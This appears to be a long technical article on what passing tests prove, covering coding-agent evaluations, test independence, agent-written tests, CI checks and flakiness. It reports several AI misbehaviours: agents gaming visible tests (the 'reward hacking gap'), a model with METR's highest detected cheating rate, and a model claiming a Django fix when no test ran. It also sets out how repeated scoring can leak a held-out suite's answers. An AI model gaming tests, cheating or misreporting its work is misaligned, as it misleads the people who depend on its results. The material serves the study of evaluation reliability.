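Agents nearly always passed almost all of the visible tests, so their visible scores were useless for comparing them. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under each of three search methods. The difference tended to be smaller for more capable models and larger for bigger programs. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, but size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

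Zhao and his colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap" and interpret any positive value as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests. That goes too far, because a test that needs several features to work at once is harder to pass than a test of one feature. Even an author who had never seen the visible tests would probably do better on them.

The researchers' own data include a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different test suite. It passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs, which a compiler should reject and which the other suite did not include. Because nobody developed the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, fitting to them cannot explain the 14.5-point gap. To measure the effect of seeing the tests,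 the researchers would need to compare agents that had seen them with agents that had not.

An experiment from an earlier version of the work gives better evidence that revision itself can do harm. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers compared each program's speed in isolation, which the agents could measure, with its effect in a realistic workload. After 10 rounds of revision, the success rate was 26.4 percentage points higher in isolation than in the realistic workload. After 100 rounds, the difference was 57.8 points. The experiment concerned speed rather than correctness, but the agents had the same incentive to improve what they could measure.

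### A measurement that depends on what counts as a pass

Special-casing and similar tricks also distort measurements of what AI models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these cases:

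| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. It could also be too high if some cheating went undetected. Leaving the cases out avoids assuming that the model could or could not have solved those tasks honestly, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

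METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Adding tests and withholding them

Stronger tests leave less room for overfitting. For the small programs Smith and his co-authors studied, patches did better on the separate tests when the tools had worked with a stronger suite. The SpecBench results are less consistent. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Several other gaps hardly changed. The researchers suggest that extra tests help an agent that can do the work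 but has had no reason to, and may not help when the work is too difficult for it.

Each added test can also reject correct code, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found. The risk is greatest when the expected answers come from one particular solution. Wu and his co-authors mention a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which had different code from the developers' own patches, and some of those changed different parts of the program. A rule that required an exact match would have rejected all 45.

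A rule based on behaviour is fairer but can still reject correct patches. Rejecting every patch that PatchDiff could distinguish from the official fix would have removed the 22 wrong patches in the sample, along with the 4 correct ones and 51 that may have been acceptable.

Held-out tests address overfitting more directly. Whoever writes the code sees neither their content nor their results until the code is final, and so cannot fit the code to them. For example, a table of stored answers does not help with a program that is not in the table. If the held-out tests are also a random sample of real use, the 3/n rule from reliability testing applies to them, but not to tests that guided the code's development.

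Withheld tests are still a finite sample, and their expected answers can still be wrong. A model may also have seen a benchmark's solutions during training, as GPT-5.2 apparently had when it recalled the name of a Django parameter. Wu and colleagues recommend recording such exposure separately from overfitting, since hiding a test while the model works does not remove what it learned in training.

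### How a held-out suite wears out

Held-out tests lose some of their value whenever somebody uses a result to decide what to submit next. Suppose a team has 3,000 held-out tests that are a random sample of real use. If the first program it tries passes them all, the team can claim with 95 percent confidence that the program fails in fewer than one in 1,000 real uses.

If 99 programs fail and the hundredth passes, the team must make a weaker claim, because bad programs have had 100 chances to pass by luck. Dividing the permitted 5 percent risk of error equally among the 100 attempts raises the 3 in the 3/n rule to ln(100/0.05), or about 7.6. The team can then claim only that the program fails on fewer than about one demand in 400. The same limit applies if the author revises the program after each failure, provided the author learns only that it failed, because the author could have planned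 the same sequence of attempts in advance.

Reported scores can reveal which inputs a held-out suite tests and what answers it expects. Suppose the suite tests a leap-year function on some of the years from 1 to 400 and reports how many answers are right. An author can submit `y % 4 == 0`, then reverse the answer for a single year and resubmit. If the score rises, the new answer is right. If it falls, the old one was right, and if it stays the same, the suite does not test that year.

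After at most 401 submissions, the author has a function that passes every held-out test. If the suite includes the years 100 and 200 but not 300, the function is still wrong for 300, and the author never needed to learn the century rule. If the report named the failed tests, two submissions would be enough.

Developers can also select for success on particular tests without intending to cheat, by repeatedly submitting an agent to a leaderboard and keeping whatever changes raise its score. Some of those changes will be real improvements and others will only suit the benchmark, and the score doesn't show which are which. Fresh tests can help distinguish them, as long as nobody has used the results of those tests to choose the agent.

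## When the author of the code also writes the tests

An author who can see the tests may fit the code to them. If the same person also writes the tests, he or she may fit the tests to the code, usually by accident. A programmer who misunderstands a task may write wrong code and then write tests that expect its wrong answers. The tests pass because they and the code are based on the same misunderstanding.

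A check is *independent* to the extent that its errors are unrelated to errors in the code it tests. The fifth premise of the argument from a pass to correctness depends on independence, because wrong code can pass its tests when both contain the same mistake. People often judge independence by who wrote the tests or whether the tests came before the code, but it also matters whether the tester had read the code and where the expected answers came from.

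### Where a test comes from

| Question | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| Did the test exist before the code? | If so, nobody can have copied the expected answer from the code's output (premise 3), and an early run shows that the test is able to fail (premise 4). The author may still fit the code to it (premise 5). |
| Did somebody else write the test? | Another person may not share the author's misunderstanding (premises 3 and 5) and may think of other inputs (premise 4). |
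| Had the tester read the code? | The code shows which branches need a test (premise 4), but reading it can draw the tester into the author's view of the problem (premise 5). |
| Where did the expected answer come from? | An answer from the specification can be right when the code is wrong. An answer recorded from the code cannot (premise 3). |

The answers can combine in any way. Suppose the author of `y % 4 == 0` believes that every fourth year is a leap year. A test for 1900 could come about in several ways:

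| How somebody wrote the test for 1900 | Expected answer | `y % 4 == 0` | Correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author, before the code, from memory | true | passes | fails |
| The author, after the code, from memory | true | passes | fails |
| A colleague, by running the function and recording the result | true | passes | fails |
| The author, after the code, from a calendar | false | fails | passes |
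| A colleague who has not read the code, from a calendar | false | fails | passes |

Only the source of the expected answer matters here. Writing the test first doesn't help if the author relies on a false memory, and having a colleague write it doesn't help if the colleague copies the function's output. The author could check a calendar but has no reason to, because the answer for 1900 seems obvious. A colleague who knows the century rule would probably think to test 1900.

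A programmer's beliefs can also enter a test through *mocks*, which stand in for other components while the test runs. Someone who wrote a booking system might test it with a mock of the leap-year function that returns true for 1900. The test would then check the booking system against the programmer's belief about the function, and would pass regardless of what the real function returned.

### Tests that record present behaviour

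Programmers sometimes deliberately record a program's output and use it as the expected answer in a *characterisation test* or *snapshot test*. Such a test detects changes in the output, which is useful when a programmer wants to reorganise old code without altering what it does, but it can't show that the output is right. Recordings of the leap-year function's output for all 400 years of a cycle would expose any accidental change to its behaviour. The hardening tests that Meta generates work in the same way, since the system keeps only those that pass on the current code.

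A passing recording means that the code gives the same answer as before. Once somebody adds the century rule, three of the 400 recordings fail, and a person has to decide whether the new answers are better. Many tools have a single command that replaces every recorded answer. This saves work, but it records new faults along with intended changes unless somebody reads the differences.

### A limit that more tests cannot lower

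The cost of a shared misunderstanding is easy to calculate. Suppose the code is wrong, and let c be the probability that the tests share the misunderstanding that made it wrong. Tests that share it pass. If they don't share it, suppose that each test misses the fault with probability m, independently of the others. The false-pass rate after n tests is then

q = c + (1 − c)mⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but q never falls below c. The following table assumes that m is one half, that the code had an even chance of being correct before testing, and that correct code always passes.

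| Number of tests | Correct given a pass, c = 0 | Correct given a pass, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 65% |
| 5 | 97% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% |
| No limit | 100% | 91% |

The shared misunderstanding makes little difference after one test but accounts for nearly all of the remaining doubt after ten. However many tests the same author adds, passing them all multiplies the odds that the code is correct by at most 1/c, here 10.

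The limit comes only from mistakes that the code and its tests share. An author who knows the calendar rule but types 5 instead of 4 will probably write a test that catches the slip. Self-written tests are therefore good at finding code that doesn't do what its author intended, but poor at finding mistakes in the intention itself. How much this matters depends on the size of c, which a test report doesn't show. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on separately written programs.

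### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. This can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The assumption also matters for ordinary testing, because working out a test's expected answer amounts to writing a second version of the program for a single input.

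Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work among themselves. They received 15 sample inputs with answers, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that they wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

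The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But they failed together far too often:

| Programs failing on the same input | Observed | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 1,255 | about 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | less than 1 |

The expected numbers are calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. On each of two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from habits at just one of them.

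About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. Other students, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Like the missing century rule, this error left out a case. It made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

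Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that a compiler or a test catches mistakes peculiar to one person more easily, so the shared ones remain. Their specification is an unlikely cause, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. Ordinary specifications are rarely as free of errors, and an ambiguous sentence can mislead both the programmer and the tester.

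The published counts also show that a check can be far from independent and still catch most mistakes. When one program failed on an input, another program picked at random failed on it 1.8 percent of the time. That is about 26 times the average failure rate, so the failures were not independent. Even so, comparing the two programs' outputs would have exposed at least 98 percent of the failures. The average depends heavily on one program that accounted for half of all failures, but the general point holds.

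Voting gave a similar result. The average program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, and the average group of three programs, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 0.004 percent. That is roughly an 18-fold improvement, but it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said the programs were too small to allow much diversity, the testing was inadequate, and the classroom programmers, who worked without a prescribed method, had not followed the N-version process at all. They also said that identical faults were rare in their own experiments.

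Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, applied after the students had done their own testing, and the programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics' programs were also small. Their latest specification was ten times as long, but much of the extra length told programmers which algorithms to use, which reduced diversity. Experience did not prevent shared faults. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program with faults that made it fail on the same inputs as the program of a student at the other university who had no professional experience.

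The most important point in Knight and Leveson's reply is that the critics had counted identical faults, while they had counted failures on the same input. Different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same difficult input. Knight and Leveson found no sign in the published papers that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test 20 other programs for independence, and also rejected it.

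Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on independence, but it leaves open how large the effect would be in bigger programs written by professional teams. They had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications. They also write that if programmers are likely to make certain errors, the people who construct test data are likely to make them too, which matters more here than the argument about voting. They cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together.

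Seeing no joint failures in testing is weak evidence that program versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, suppose that each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and that joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An assessor who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of three in 100 million hours, less than 1/300 of the actual rate.

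### Writing the tests first

In *test-driven development*, a programmer writes a small test, watches it fail, writes enough code to make it pass, cleans up the code and repeats. The initial failure shows that the test can detect when the code is missing. Because the test is written first, the programmer also can't copy the expected answer from the code's output.

*On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming* (Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano, 2005) compared students who wrote tests first with students who wrote them afterwards. On average, the test-first group wrote more tests but did not produce better programs. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2017) studied 39 professionals. Those who worked in short, steady steps tended to get better results, but whether they wrote the tests or the code first had no important influence.

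These studies judged the finished programs with separate acceptance tests, so they provide some evidence about correctness, at least for small tasks. They don't measure the value of having someone else write the tests, because the same person wrote the code and the tests in both groups. An author who is wrong about whether 1900 was a leap year will make the same mistake whether the tests are written before the code or after it. The results are what one would expect if the order of work changes how much people test more than what they believe.

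### Tests written by coding agents

A coding agent often writes the code, chooses the test inputs and supplies the expected answers in a single session. Those answers can be unreliable. In the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, wrong expected answers were the main reason AI-written tests reported so few of the hard faults they triggered.

Even tests that expect the correct answers may hardly depend on the code. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 tasks that required new tests for existing open-source code. The agent's tests must pass on the working code and fail when a stub that does nothing replaces the relevant part. This is a crude form of mutation testing, with a single very large fault.

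One task concerned paperless-ngx, a document manager that can process incoming mail according to rules. The stub replaced the whole body of the function that applies a rule with `return 0`. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had written a test with two messages that the program had already seen, so the correct behaviour was to do nothing. The test checked that the function returned 0, made no calls to the mail server and left both messages in place. The stub did all three, so the test passed.

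The reference tests used situations in which the function has to do something. For example, when it marks unread messages as read, the number of calls rises from 0 to 2, and when it deletes messages, the mailbox shrinks from 3 messages to 1. The stub fails these checks. GPT-5.4's scenario is reasonable to include, but it needed to be paired with one in which the function had to act.

Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found weak assertions among the best models' failures. Agents tested what a function should do but rarely what it should leave unchanged. Writing more tests did not help much, and better models tended to write fewer, more precise ones. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, scored highest, completing 44 percent of the test-writing tasks. Completing a task also required an accurate list of the new tests and coverage of every behaviour that the human experts considered essential,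 so the test suites in the other 56 percent did not necessarily pass on a stub.

The stub check measures whether tests react to the code, not whether the answers they expect are right. The mistaken test that expects true for 1900 would satisfy the check, because it passes on `y % 4 == 0` and fails on a stub that always returns false. Because the agent's tests must pass on the existing code, a test that exposed a real fault in that code would count against the agent.

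### What an agent's own pass is worth

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, measured how often an agent's patch is correct when the agent first sees tests pass. They recorded AI models working on problems from SWE-bench Verified, saved the intermediate patches and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on them. For 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, they classified the tests behind the first pass:

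| What the agent had run | Share of runs | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module where the hidden tests belong | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests from the project | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Could not be classified | 22% | 70% |

Even when the agent ran the right test file, 28 percent of the patches failed the hidden tests, which the benchmark adds only for the evaluation. The agent's passing run showed that the patch had not broken the older tests in the file, but it was weaker evidence that the patch had solved the new problem. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, since OpenAI's review found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct code.

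Across the whole table, about 68 percent of the patches were correct when a test first passed. In the three main sets of tasks, between 66 and 75 percent of the agent's finished patches were correct, including those from runs in which it never saw a recognisable test pass. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers unfinished patches and the second covers finished ones, but it suggests that an observer could learn little from a pass beyond the agent's usual success rate.

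More testing by the same agent seldom changed the outcome. With mini-SWE-agent, a simple set of tools, the model ran an average of 18 more commands after its first pass, mostly for further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In one analysis of 414 runs, 125 patches were wrong at the first pass, and 122 of these runs still ended with a wrong patch. Yang and colleagues later revised the scoring rule behind these counts, so the exact numbers may change. A high value of c would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that sees the problem and can't solve it.

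The tools made a difference. With SWE-agent, which gives the model a fuller set of commands and a review step, the same model fixed 24 failing patches after the first attempt and broke only 3 that had been passing. SWE-agent also cost 2.6 times as much to run.

The study offers a limited comparison between tests an agent writes and tests it inherits. With mini-SWE-agent, the model's success rate fell by at most 3.9 percentage points when the researchers ended a run at the first pass of the project's own tests. When they also accepted a successful run of any Python script, it fell by 8.7 points. Inherited tests have an advantage because nobody wrote them to suit the new patch. But the table gives the same 60 percent for the agent's scripts as for the project's less relevant tests, so a test's relevance to the problem may matter as much as who wrote it. All eight models in the study were openly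 available, and most ran with extended reasoning turned off, so stronger commercial agents may do better.

### Whether a second model helps

If an author's tests repeat the author's mistakes, another person or, now, another AI model can write the tests instead. Cost used to be the main obstacle to producing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, and that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with the approach again.

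Suppose two test writers each have a 10 percent chance of sharing the code author's misunderstanding. If those chances are independent, both writers will share it only 1 percent of the time, so adding the second writer lowers the limit on the false-pass rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. The limit stays at 10 percent if the second writer shares the misunderstanding whenever the first does.

The cheapest way to get a second judgment on a patch is to ask a fresh session of the same model, which has the same training but no access to the earlier conversation. Yang and colleagues gave a new session of Qwen3.6-27B only the issue, the patch and the output of the passing test, and asked whether to submit the patch. This judge did no better than a simple rule that submitted a patch once it had passed tests twice. Both lowered the success rate by half a percentage point, but the rule saved 20.8 percent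 of the cost and the judge saved 14 percent. The judge erred mainly by being too cautious, asking for more work on 160 of 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests.

Different models find different faults. When Xie and colleagues searched for errors in accepted contest programs, five agents together exposed many more wrong programs than Codex alone. But models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

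Those questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the 60 percent is not an estimate of c for code and tests. It is still evidence against assuming that two good models from different companies are independent. Changing models also cannot remove an error that comes from the instructions. If a task description says only that every fourth year is a leap year, any model that follows it faithfully will expect true for 1900, while a tester working from a calendar would expect false.

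## What a passing build shows in continuous integration

The second premise in arguing from a pass to correctness is that the checks ran on the code the team is about to merge. Programmers who run tests on their own computers can see which tests ran and on which version of the code. In continuous integration, an automated system selects both, and most people see only the outcome, usually a green tick or a red cross beside the pull request.

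Suppose a programmer adds the missing century rule to the leap-year function and opens a pull request on GitHub, which hosts code and has its own CI service, GitHub Actions. A configuration file in the project defines a *workflow* of one or more *jobs*, such as compiling the code or running the tests. A *build* is one run of a workflow.

### Which code the build tests

A *commit* is a saved version of the code, and a *branch* is a series of commits. The programmer's commits are on one branch and the shared code is on another, usually called main, which other people keep changing. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a build for a pull request normally tests a temporary commit that merges the two branches. If the branches contain conflicting edits, the build does not run until somebody resolves the conflict.

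A passing build shows that the tests passed on the programmer's branch combined with main as it was when the build ran. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* states that required checks must pass on the latest commit, so if the programmer adds another commit, the tests must pass again. But if somebody else changes main, the team may merge a combination that no build has tested.

### Which tests run, and where

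Large projects often have too many tests to run them all on every change. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a BMW project with 7.8 million lines of code, about 6,000 test files and about 34,000 commits in 90 days. Running every test file on every commit would require more than two million test file runs a day.

CI can select tests by tracing which ones depend on the changed code, but this is difficult when a system combines several programming languages. In *predictive test selection*, a machine-learning model instead scores each test for its relevance to the change, and CI runs only the highest-scoring tests. Such models usually learn from past test failures, but Jungwirth and colleagues trained theirs on which tests and code programmers had changed together. Their model scored 0.88 on a measure of how early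 failing tests appear in the ranking, where values near 1 are best, and did almost as well as models trained on failures. That score does not show how many failures a team would miss by running only the top tenth of the ranking.

Leaving out any test can raise the false-pass rate. Suppose the full suite accepts 20 percent of wrong changes and catches the other 80 percent. If the selected tests miss 5 percent of the changes the full suite catches, the rate rises to 24 percent. Running the full suite overnight will catch those changes, but only after the team has merged them.

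Sometimes the selected tests never start. Gao describes an AI model's patch for Django that used a name it had not imported, in a function that the test runner also calls. The runner crashed before it reached either of the two requested tests. Gao counts the result as unknown because neither test ran, but the model reported the problem as fixed. In another case, a patch to the testing tool pytest accidentally deleted a value that pytest needs when it starts. When Gao restored the value, the tests ran, and the one for the original problem failed.

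A crash normally makes the build fail, but the build can still pass if a script counts the failed tests and treats zero as success, since a run that crashed before reaching the tests has no failed tests. The build can also pass if a wrong folder name leaves the runner with no tests to run. Comparing the number of tests that ran with the number expected would reveal both problems.

The result also depends on the environment. CI usually runs the tests on a temporary virtual machine, with a particular operating system, set of libraries and date. Jungwirth and colleagues mention tests that fail only in February of a leap year. Such a test, written in 2026, would pass in every build until February 2028. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Project Flakiness*, studied 649 projects in OpenStack, a collection of open-source software for running data centres. They found 1,105 tests that were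 flaky in some projects but stable in others. A pass in one environment is therefore only indirect evidence of how the software will behave in another, such as the servers on which customers will use it.

### How GitHub summarises the results

A team can make a job a *required status check*, which normally blocks merging a pull request until the check passes. But GitHub also accepts some checks that never ran. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check must be "successful, skipped, or neutral". In July 2026, GitHub's *Status checks* stated that "a job that is skipped will report its status as 'Success'", and that it will not prevent merging even if the check is required.

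| What happened to the required check | Effect on merging |
|---|---|
| The job ran and passed | allows it |
| The job ran and failed | blocks it |
| A condition in the configuration skipped the job | allows it |
| GitHub skipped the job because an earlier job failed | may allow it |
| A filter skipped the whole workflow | blocks it, because the check stays pending |

Teams have good reasons to skip some checks, such as avoiding slow browser tests when somebody corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation. If they filter out the whole workflow, the required check stays pending and nobody can merge the correction. Filtering at the job level solves this because a skipped job counts as passed, but a filter that wrongly skips the tests will then let untested code through with a green mark.

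Suppose, as in the fourth row of the table, that a team requires only one final job, called "all tests passed", which runs after the test jobs. If a test job fails, GitHub skips the final job, and the failure may not block the merge. GitHub recommends a setting that makes the final job run regardless of earlier results. The team still has to make that job check those results, or it will pass every time.

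CircleCI, another CI service, originally planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes too. It explains in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it decided to report nothing for them, so that required checks "must actually run and pass". A skipped required job therefore blocks the merge, which is safer but inconvenient for someone who is only correcting a spelling mistake.

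### Flaky tests and retries

A flaky test can fail on correct code because of timing, a network problem or data left behind by another test. Even if each test rarely does this, a large suite can fail often. If each of 1,000 tests independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on correct code, the probability that they all pass is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.

Many teams therefore retry failed tests. If CI runs each test up to three times and accepts any pass, a test will spuriously fail all three runs only once in a billion times, so nearly every build of correct code passes.

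Retries also let faulty code pass. Suppose a change introduces a fault that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order, and it makes a test fail in 30 percent of runs. If the build passes when any of three attempts passes, the fault is caught only when all three fail. The probability of that is 0.3^3, or 2.7 percent, so the fault gets through 97.3 percent of the time.

| How often the fault makes the test fail | Passes with one attempt | Passes with up to three attempts |
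|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 27.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

CI could record that a test failed before it passed, but the record would be hard to use in a suite this flaky, where an average build of sound code contains one spurious failure. If one change in 100 introduces the 30 percent fault, that fault causes only about one in 500 of the failures that are followed by a pass on the second attempt. Programmers who ignore such failures are nearly always right, but they also miss the real fault. If each test failed spuriously only once in 100,000 runs, about one in six of these failures would be real, and they would be worth investigating.

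Jungwirth and colleagues cite earlier work in which flaky tests caused up to 84 percent of the changes from pass to fail at Google, and 99 percent in a study of Google's Chrome browser. In their own analysis of JabRef, a reference manager, over 90 percent of 1,065 test failures in 50 months were flaky. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites a much lower figure for projects on the CI service Travis, where 18 percent of test-suite runs failed but only 13 percent of those failures were flaky. Part of the difference may come from how many real failures each project has. If programmers find most of their own mistakes before they submit a change, the failures that remain are mostly flaky.

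The largest recent count comes from *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026), which covers about 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. Ge and Zhang excluded reruns that happened only because a newcomer's build had needed approval, leaving 52,610 builds that had been rerun. In 35,634 of these (68 percent), at least one job failed in one run and passed in another. It took more than one rerun to show this for 10,406 builds, and as many as 20 for some.

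The flaky builds were only 0.7 percent of all builds, but that is a minimum. People seldom rerun a build that passed, so the count would miss an intermittent fault that did not cause a failure on the first run.

### Two changes that pass alone and fail together

Even without flaky tests, two sound changes can produce broken code. Suppose a shop's program has a function that returns an item's price in dollars. One programmer changes it to return cents and updates every existing caller. Meanwhile, another programmer adds an order page that calls the function and adds a delivery charge of 5 dollars. For an item that costs 20 dollars, the results are:

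| Code tested | The function returns | Total on the new page | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main and the first change | 2000 | no such page | pass |
| Main and the second change | 20 | $25 | pass |
| Main and both changes | 2000 | $2,005 | fail |

The two changes are in different files, so GitHub finds no merge conflict. If both builds ran before either merge, both pull requests have a green mark and the team can merge them. The result in the third row also depends on the new page's test calling the real function. If the test uses a mock that returns 20, it will still pass on the combined code.

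To prevent such accidents, GitHub offers a *strict* rule that each pull request must include the latest version of main before anyone can merge it. Once the first change is merged, the second programmer has to update and rerun the tests, which then fail. GitHub's *Protected Branches Improvements* explains that the rule later became optional because every merge makes all the other open pull requests out of date, which burdens busy teams. If a build takes half an hour and pull requests must be merged one at a time, a team can merge at most 48 a day. The alternative *loose* rule lets teams merge without updating, but GitHub warns that checks may then fail after the merge.

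### Merge queues and batches

A *merge queue* tests combined changes without making each programmer wait for the one before. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, when a pull request joins the queue, GitHub builds it together with main and every pull request ahead of it. For the shop's two changes, one build tests main with the first change and another tests main with both. If a build fails, GitHub removes the pull request responsible, and the ones behind it need new builds without it.

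In the shop's case, the first build passes and the second fails, so GitHub removes the order page from the queue. If the order page had joined the queue first, GitHub would have removed the change to cents instead.

Flaky behaviour can also cause the wrong change to be rejected. Suppose the first pull request in the queue has a fault that makes a test fail in 30 percent of runs. The second pull request is sound, but its build includes the first one's fault. With one attempt per build, there is a 21 percent chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the first build passes and the second fails, in which case GitHub merges the faulty change and removes the sound one from the queue.

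Queues waste builds when many changes fail. If each change independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, the nine changes ahead of the tenth will all pass only 39 percent of the time. If any of them fails, the tenth needs another build.

Uber built a more elaborate queue, SubmitQueue, designed to keep the main branch always green, meaning that every commit on the branch must pass every build step. Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues describe the design in *Keeping Master Green at Scale*. Juloori, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CI at Scale* that more than 4,000 engineers use the system to merge tens of thousands of changes a month.

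SubmitQueue starts builds for several possible outcomes at once. The second change in a queue may need testing both with the first and without it, in case the first fails. The third change has four possible combinations ahead of it, so three changes need up to seven builds and ten need up to 1,023. A machine-learning model predicts which changes will pass, and SubmitQueue runs the builds it is most likely to need. It also analyses which changes could affect each other, and tests unrelated ones separately. This avoids many builds, but the guarantee then depends on the analysis finding every connection between changes.

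Wrong guesses waste computing time. Juloori and colleagues estimate that SubmitQueue abandoned 40 to 65 percent of its builds before they finished. They changed it to predict how long each build would take, skip unlikely combinations of changes, and let a small change overtake a large one if the small change's build gave the same result with and without the large one. Uber's use of CI resources then fell by about 53 percent, and the 95th-percentile waiting time fell by 37 percent. A simpler improvement is to process changes in a better order. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) reports that using a model to choose the next pull request raised the average number of merges from 199 to as many as 212 a day in a simulation of BMW's merge system.

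Another way to save builds is to test several changes as a *batch*. If the batch passes, the team merges them all after a single build. If it fails, the team has to find the change responsible, for example by testing each one separately. Suppose each change has a 5 percent chance of failing. A batch of ten then passes 60 percent of the time, and the team needs about five builds per batch on average instead of ten. At a 20 percent chance, the batch passes only 11 percent of the time and the average is 9.9 builds, so batching saves almost nothing.

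A passing batch is also weaker evidence about each change in it, because one change may hide a fault in another. The combined code works but may stop working if the team later removes the change that hid the fault. An option in GitHub's merge queue has a similar effect, because it lets pull requests with failed checks merge as long as the last one in their group passes. GitHub suggests this option for teams whose tests fail intermittently.

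### What another passing build adds

A project that has had passing builds for a year may have passed the same tests thousands of times. Each pass is useful evidence that the latest change did not break the behaviour those tests check, but it is hardly any evidence about other behaviour, such as the faulty leap-year function's answer for 1900.

Faults in untested behaviour can accumulate while every build passes. If one change in 100 breaks something that no test checks, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the next 100 changes will do so. After 1,000 changes, the project will have gained about ten such faults, minus any that have been found and fixed.

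If tests that have always passed start to fail on unchanged code, something around the code may have changed, such as a library, an outside service or the date. Some teams run a build every night partly to detect such changes.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it released a Falcon update that crashed Windows computers around the world. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft put the number at about 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

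The release contained no new program code. Part of Falcon, called the sensor, runs inside the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike can update it to detect new attacks by sending it files of matching rules, which a component called the Content Interpreter applies to activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as "configuration data" and "not code". The new rules had passed an automated check before release.

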